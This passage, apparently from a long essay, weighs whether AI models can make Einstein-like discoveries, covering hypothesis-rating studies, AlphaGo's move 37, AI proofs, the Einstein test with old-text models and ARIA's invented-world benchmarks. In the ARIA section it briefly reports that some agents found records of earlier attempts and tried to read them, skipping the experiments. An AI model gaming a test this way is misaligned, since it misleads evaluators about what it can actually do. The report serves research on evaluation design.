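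The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent, while human authors did so far more often. This is a weakness, because scientists learn a great deal from finding that a plausible cause has no effect. Models without a reasoning stage tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors. That counts against the common view that language models can only repeat the average of what they have read.

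The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue a model's hypotheses, however highly they rated them. The scores were lowest in the social sciences. When Bao and colleagues used language models as judges, the models gave mostly upper-middle ratings and strongly favoured other models' hypotheses for novelty.

The study is good evidence about a model's typical idea but much weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because a group's average does not determine how often it produces something exceptional. If the quality of human ideas followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only ideas above 4 were breakthroughs, people would have one breakthrough in about 32,000 ideas. A model whose ideas were better on average, at 0.3, but varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.7, would have one in about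 16 million. Experts who rated a few thousand ideas from each would prefer the model's, although people would make breakthroughs about 500 times as often. A model whose ideas were worse on average but varied more could just as easily make breakthroughs more often than people.

The sample is also too small to contain many rare successes. If one idea in 10,000 were exceptional, 25,139 sets of ratings would cover about two or three such ideas, and fewer if several scientists rated the same idea.

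More fundamentally, the raters might not recognise a breakthrough. The commentators in Seoul would have given move 37 a low score just after AlphaGo played it. Scientists who prefer familiar hypotheses would probably also have given Wegener's theory of continental drift a low score. Bao and colleagues trained a model that predicted the experts' preferences up to 27 per cent better than the leading alternatives. Such a model could help to discard weak ideas. But it resembles AlphaGo's imitation policy, and AlphaGo could play move 37 only because the value network's evaluation outweighed that policy. For most scientific hypotheses, only an experiment can show that the experts are wrong.

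### Where the successes cluster

The table compares move 37 with the main cases, leaving out the enzyme system because biologists still disagree about what the agents discovered.

| Case | Who posed the problem | Who or what judged the answer | Human help | How experts saw the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | The inventors of Go | The game, then stronger programs | None during the game | Hardly any would have considered it |
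| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Mathematicians | An exact calculation | A starting program and scoring code | An ordinary search with an unexpected use of complex numbers |
| OpenAI's 377 results | Mostly mathematicians | Lean, for about half | Almost none | Too early to tell |
| 3SUM and APSP | Computer scientists | Two leading experts | Simplifying and strengthening the proof | The result contradicted a common assumption |
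| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Lean and other proof checkers | Months of guidance | Astonishing to Alpöge, unread by most others |
| Co-scientist's bacterial hypothesis | Penadés's laboratory | Experiments it had already done | A short description and an earlier paper | The same as their own |

The clearest successes are on problems where an answer is quick and easy to check. This matters most when a model fails often. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and discard more than 3,600 failures because each attempt took hours and a machine could do much of the checking. If each attempt had needed a month in a laboratory, the 4,000 attempts would have taken more than 300 years of laboratory time. Fast checking also helps during training, because a company can automatically reward a model for each correct proof.

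Mathematics may seem further ahead of biology than it is, because a proof takes a day to check while a biological discovery made in September could take years to confirm. Some of the gap should therefore close with time. Quick checking also doesn't guarantee success, since the model failed on most of the 4,000 problems even though a correct proof of any of them could have been checked.

Experts also judge answers that computers cannot check. The referees in the First Proof exercise assessed clarity as well as correctness, and Alpöge's proof would have failed on clarity.

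Several of these results are more important than move 37, which changed how people play one game. Whether any of them is a different kind of achievement depends on what the model had to invent. AlphaGo chose among about 325 empty points, all of which it could list. Claude had no list of possible steps for its proof and had to come up with intermediate constructions, such as the chain of theta lifts. AlphaGo also had a value network that estimated how promising each position was, whereas Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. The proof therefore required more invention than move 37, although Alpöge supplied some of the judgement about where to look.

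The two are alike in another respect. Riemann posed the question in 1859, and Claude's proof did not change what counts as a proof. Hassabis, who thinks a conjecture like Riemann's is harder to come up with than to prove, could still call the proof extrapolation. He might have to reconsider if mathematicians find a new concept in it that they can use elsewhere, but it will probably take them years to find out.

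The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is the closest match to move 37. In both cases, experts had a well-founded rule about what was worth trying, and a machine showed that it was wrong. The direct gain was also small each time. Other moves were about as good as move 37, and the 3SUM result saves less than 2 per cent on a billion numbers. But Go players had to wait for stronger programs to confirm AlphaGo's judgement, and those programs could still be mistaken. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have a proof, so computer scientists can stop relying on the hypothesis at once.

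## Whether a machine can change the question

When language models have made discoveries in mathematics, people have usually supplied the question. Hassabis proposed the Einstein test to find out whether a machine can do more than answer such questions. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before a great discovery, then see whether it makes the discovery itself.

The Einstein test has two versions. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discusses one in which the model's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to come up with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Hassabis presented the other at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In that version, the model's knowledge stops in 1911 and it has to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, Hassabis says current systems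 "clearly can't" invent special relativity this way.

### What physicists knew in 1901 and 1911

In 1901 physicists had two successful theories that conflicted. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, so someone moving towards a lamp should measure faster light. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a single fixed speed. Most physicists assumed that this was its speed relative to the ether, an invisible medium thought to fill space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether by sending light along two perpendicular paths, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect.

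Special relativity uses an equation that physicists before Einstein had already written down:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest, v is the speed of a second observer, and c is the speed of light. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) notes that Einstein's predecessors, such as Poincaré, called t′ "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be the time the moving observer's clock really shows. On a ship travelling at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8, so the ship's clock records eight years during a journey that takes ten by clocks at home.

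The exact cutoff therefore matters. Lorentz published his equations in nearly final form in 1904. A model trained on them would mainly have to reinterpret them, but a model whose training data ended in 1901 would also have to find them, or identify the close equivalents in a book Joseph Larmor published in 1900. Even the model with the 1901 cutoff would have some help with the interpretation, because Poincaré had argued in 1898 that people have no direct way to tell whether two distant events happen at the same time.

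By 1911 Einstein had also taken the first large step towards general relativity. In 1907 he realised that a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall exactly as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though the angle he calculated was half the correct one. He did not yet think of gravity as the curvature of space and time or have the equations to describe it.

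A model with a 1911 cutoff would already have the equivalence principle, which Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. It would still have to think of curvature and then carry out a difficult mathematical search. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations for general relativity in 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by two years. Testing whether a machine could find the equivalence principle itself would require a 1906 cutoff.

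### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test in 2026 in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model on text from before 1900, which gave it less knowledge than either of Hassabis's versions allows. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists the model as GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

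*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. One answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905, but the model did not develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, sounding like old physics books without connecting the facts.

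Answers like this are hard to judge because someone who knows about photons will recognise them in a phrase about pulses more readily than a physicist of 1900 would. Einstein's version also predicted that the energy of each electron depends on the colour of the light, not its brightness. A fair judge would ask the model for a similar prediction before giving it much credit.

The prompt with the lift also described the thought experiment and asked what it shows about gravity, so the model did not have to think of comparing acceleration with gravity and only had to draw the conclusion.

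*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on an earlier revolution, the change from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy. The researchers trained a model with only 110 million parameters on about 30 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of text that left out the Sun-centred theory. The model occasionally produced phrases suggesting that the Earth moves, but it could not develop them into a coherent argument for a new astronomy. It also rarely stated the old theory, and a model that cannot explain a theory is unlikely to find its flaws. Earth-centred statements made up 3.3 per cent of its output, and only 1.9 per cent after further training on Earth-centred astronomy.

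The larger models are also weak. Luo and colleagues compared several on two sets of multiple-choice questions in school science, where guessing gives about 25 per cent:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
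| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are about things that nobody knew in 1900, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder set. Nobody would expect a student with that result to invent relativity, so the failure of Hla's model is very weak evidence about what language models in general can do.

### Too little text, and some of it too new

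The models are weak partly because so little old text survives in usable form. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, while developers of modern models use tens of trillions. A dedicated set of scientific papers makes up only 0.13 per cent of the collection, although many of the books are also about science. The collection is entirely in English. Einstein published his papers of 1905, 1907 and 1911 in German, and Poincaré wrote mostly in French, so a model trained on it would miss much of what a physicist of the time could read.

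Later knowledge also gets into the training data when libraries record wrong dates or modern editors add notes to old books. Talkie's developers trained it on 260 billion tokens, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that they avoided using modern AI to transcribe the scanned pages because it might insert recent facts. Talkie could still name the American president of 1936, and it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s. A few such errors hardly matter for most purposes, but a single footnote about curved space could ruin a test on general relativity.

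Training a model to answer questions can also leak modern knowledge into it, because developers usually use example answers written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by building every answer from the words of a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used Claude to write some of the questions, which people then checked.

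Telling a powerful modern model to forget everything after 1901 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this does not reliably work. Removing the names does not always work either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein had reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when they named the historical episodes, and 48 per cent, no better than chance, when they disguised them. The exception was relativity, which the model picked every time because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, who also turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's vocabulary in *AInstein*, would have to make sure that a problem's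 structure does not reveal its source.

Even if somebody solved all these problems and trained a capable model on perfectly dated text, its failure to invent relativity would reveal little, because hardly any physicist of the time would have passed the same test. There were roughly a thousand academic physicists in 1900, and neither Lorentz nor Poincaré put special relativity in Einstein's form. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström both published theories of gravity between 1912 and 1914 that turned out to be wrong. The mathematician David Hilbert came close to the right equations in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer. Discoveries that several people made independently, such as the conservation of energy, would make a fairer historical test.

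### The argument that language models cannot jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a better-trained model would fail too. He starts from a distinction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction:** all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so they are white.
- **Induction:** these beans came from the bag and are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
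- **Abduction:** all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Abduction means proposing an explanation for an observation. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy thinks AI is already good at induction, because it learns patterns from examples, and is quickly mastering deduction, as its proofs show. He argues that neither was enough to produce general relativity.

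Induction was not enough because Einstein had almost no unexplained data. Newton's theory accounted for everything except a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Developers train a model by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory left hardly any error to reduce. Deduction was not enough because it can only work out the consequences of assumptions, and Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy concludes that he found them by abduction, using his bodily experience of weight and falling to imagine the lift. A language model has only text, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of the same leap. He suggests that models might learn to make it in simulated physical worlds where they can act and see the results.

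He accepts that language models can perform one kind of abduction, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. They can choose the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He also thinks a model that had Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. By his account, then, the 1911 version of the Einstein test already gives the model the assumption he considers hardest to reach.

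The argument about data is correct but incomplete, because physicists can also be wrong in ways that measurements do not show. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who accepted special relativity in 1905 therefore had a contradiction to resolve, even though Newton's predictions were excellent. Zahavy grants that AI could probably detect such contradictions, much as it finds bugs in code, and says that finding one is different from fixing it. That is true, but detecting this contradiction would still have given a machine a reason to look for a new theory.

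There was a second clue. In Newton's theory a falling object obeys:

mᵢ × a = m_g × g

Here mᵢ is the object's inertial mass (its resistance to being pushed), m_g is its gravitational mass (which determines how strongly gravity pulls it), a is its acceleration, and g is the strength of gravity. Everything falls at the same rate only because the two masses are equal, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they are equal, but Einstein's does. Someone who sees an object fall inside the accelerating lift is really watching the floor rise to meet it, so the object's mass makes no difference. A program that looked for exact but unexplained coincidences might well have found this one, but the coincidence would still have needed an explanation.

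### Planck's counterexample

The claim that an abductive leap needs a body is the weakest part of the argument. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, answer it with the example of the physicist Max Planck, who started quantum theory in 1900 while trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics implies that at temperature T every frequency of light has the same average energy, kT, where k is a constant. Because frequencies have no upper limit, the total energy comes out infinite.

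Planck assumed that matter can exchange energy with light of frequency ν only in units of hν, where h is another constant. The average energy then becomes:

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When one unit of energy is a tenth of kT, an oscillator's average energy is about 95 per cent of the classical value, so the old theory is nearly right. When one unit is ten times kT, the average is less than 0.05 per cent of the classical value, and the infinite total energy predicted by the old theory disappears. Planck reached this result through mathematics, and no bodily sensation suggests that energy comes in units.

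Balani and Panda say that the infinite energy drove Planck to his assumption, which he later called "an act of desperation". Historians mostly give a different account. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin, and only then looked for assumptions that would justify it. His work is still a good counterexample to the claim that discovery requires a body, but a weaker counterexample to the view that great discoveries come from data. A modern program could probably have found Planck's formula by fitting curves. It might have stopped there, because the formula already fitted and the measurements didn't require a deeper explanation.

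Balani and Panda think machines lack a penalty for being wrong. They report that a language model's uncertainty about its next word hardly changed as tasks got harder and its accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent. They propose hardware that uses more energy the longer it keeps a mistaken rule. Nobody has tested whether this would produce better hypotheses. A physical penalty also seems unnecessary, since developers already penalise errors during training and can tell an agent to keep working until it resolves a contradiction.

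Balani and Panda also summarise two other replies to Zahavy. Yong Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations without imagining a lift, by treating gravity as the effect of a particle, so there is more than one route to them. But Feynman relied on quantum field theory, which nobody had in 1911, and he knew what result he was aiming for. Michael Farmer suggests that the equivalence principle came from recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Language models are fairly good at linking distant ideas, so if Farmer is right, this leap may suit them better than Zahavy thinks.

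### Overriding the obvious answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato tested part of the dispute experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). They gave 14 language models incomplete tables with an obvious completion, then added conditions that ruled it out.

In the simplest case, one starting point leads through a hidden stage to one end point. The hidden stage can have at most three elements. An operation must rearrange them, restore their original order when done twice, and leave the element reached from the starting point in place. The obvious guess of a single element is wrong because there would be nothing to rearrange. With two elements, one has to stay in place, so the other cannot move either. There must therefore be three elements, and the operation swaps the other two.

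Three of the models gave the obvious completion in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, the obvious completion came back only once in 13,300 answers. Language models can therefore abandon their default answer and add elements that were not in the data. But Shi and colleagues had given the models the conditions and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein had to find both.

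Other evidence is mixed. Models can predict planetary orbits without learning Newton's mechanics, and 张 reports that one produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. This supports Zahavy's doubts about learning from data alone. Yet the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on that model, calls AI's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the solution introduced some small new abstractions, which it combined with ideas already in the literature. If new concepts can be small, inventing them may be a matter of degree, with models already producing minor ones and relativity at the far extreme.

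*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, raises a harder measurement problem. Models learn from text full of scientists' explanations, so a model can produce something that looks like abduction by copying the pattern of those explanations. To find out whether it has done more, testers need a question whose answer is not in the text.

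### ARIA's invented worlds

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, avoided the problem by testing models on invented science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so relying on textbook knowledge can mislead a model. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future training data.

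A system called Albert investigates each world using three to six simulated instruments. It consists of copies of one language model in different roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses which to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours, or until the Director decides the theory is complete. When the records get too long, a Chronicler summarises them.

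Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept its best run. Other language models counted how many rules the submitted theory got exactly right, and people checked many of the results. In the cause-and-effect world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five, and there were some rules that no model found.

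These results count against the claim that language models can only repeat laws they have read. Scores rose sharply in the six months before June 2026, when ARIA published them, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the scoring is generous. A model that finds every rule in only one run out of five has an almost 50% chance of finding them all at least once in three runs. Rowstron and Chadha also took no points off for false rules, so a model that added two invented laws to three correct ones scored as well as one that gave only the three. In real science, somebody would have to spend time finding out which two were false.

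Tests in invented worlds can also leak answers. In early runs, some agents found the records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated each run. They also worry that if language models help design the worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess.

In a second test, Albert had to make the best possible material from 40 ingredients, and paid for each experiment after the first 15. The goal was fixed, so the test measured judgement about which experiments were worth their cost. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Rowstron and Chadha found that giving models such tools did not always raise the score, because some wrote programs far too elaborate for the task.

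Other researchers have built similar tests. DiscoverPhysics, which the blogger amorehead describes in *A bittersweet lesson in the learning*, tests whether models can work out the physical laws of simulated worlds. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 469* on DiG-bench, a set of games in which neither the rules nor the objective is given, so a player has to find out what counts as success.

### Laws, concepts and problems

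These tests measure different abilities, and a machine could do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What people supply | What the machine has to find | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's worlds | Instruments and the task of finding the rules | The rules | Finding a law |
| DiG-bench | A game to experiment with | The rules and the objective | Finding a law and a given goal |
| Shi and colleagues' tables | The conditions and the form of the answer | A structure that meets the conditions | One part of forming a concept |
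| Einstein test, 1901 | Old physics and its puzzles | A new meaning for time | Forming a concept |
| Einstein test, 1911 | Special relativity and the equivalence principle | Gravity as curvature, with its equations | Forming a concept and finding a law |

ARIA's rules may be strange, but strange laws can still use familiar concepts. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, physicists would need new equations but not a new concept of distance. Einstein, by contrast, changed what physicists meant by time. To test whether a model can invent a concept, a designer could build a world whose rules are very hard to state without a new one. The designer would also need a way to recognise a new concept that differed from the intended one.

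None of these tests measures whether a machine can choose a good problem, because the testers have already chosen it. The 1901 version of the Einstein test would not measure this even if the testers left the puzzle out of the prompt. In April 1900 Lord Kelvin, one of Britain's most famous physicists, gave a lecture on two "clouds" over physics, the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and the failure of the classical rule for sharing out energy. Relativity later resolved the first and quantum theory the second. Kelvin had identified two of the most important problems in physics without solving either, and a model that had read his lecture could repeat his choice.

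Einstein took up the problem of gravity partly because of an assignment. In 1907 an editor asked him to write a review of relativity, and as he worked through the branches of physics he noticed that gravity did not fit. Someone could similarly ask a machine today to review a field and name the question most worth ten years of work. Experts could judge at once whether the choice was sensible, but only later whether it was a good one. If the work led nowhere, the machine's choice might not be the reason. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI can find laws in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories but still makes no comparable advance in physics, the theories that remain may be too complex, or impossible to test.
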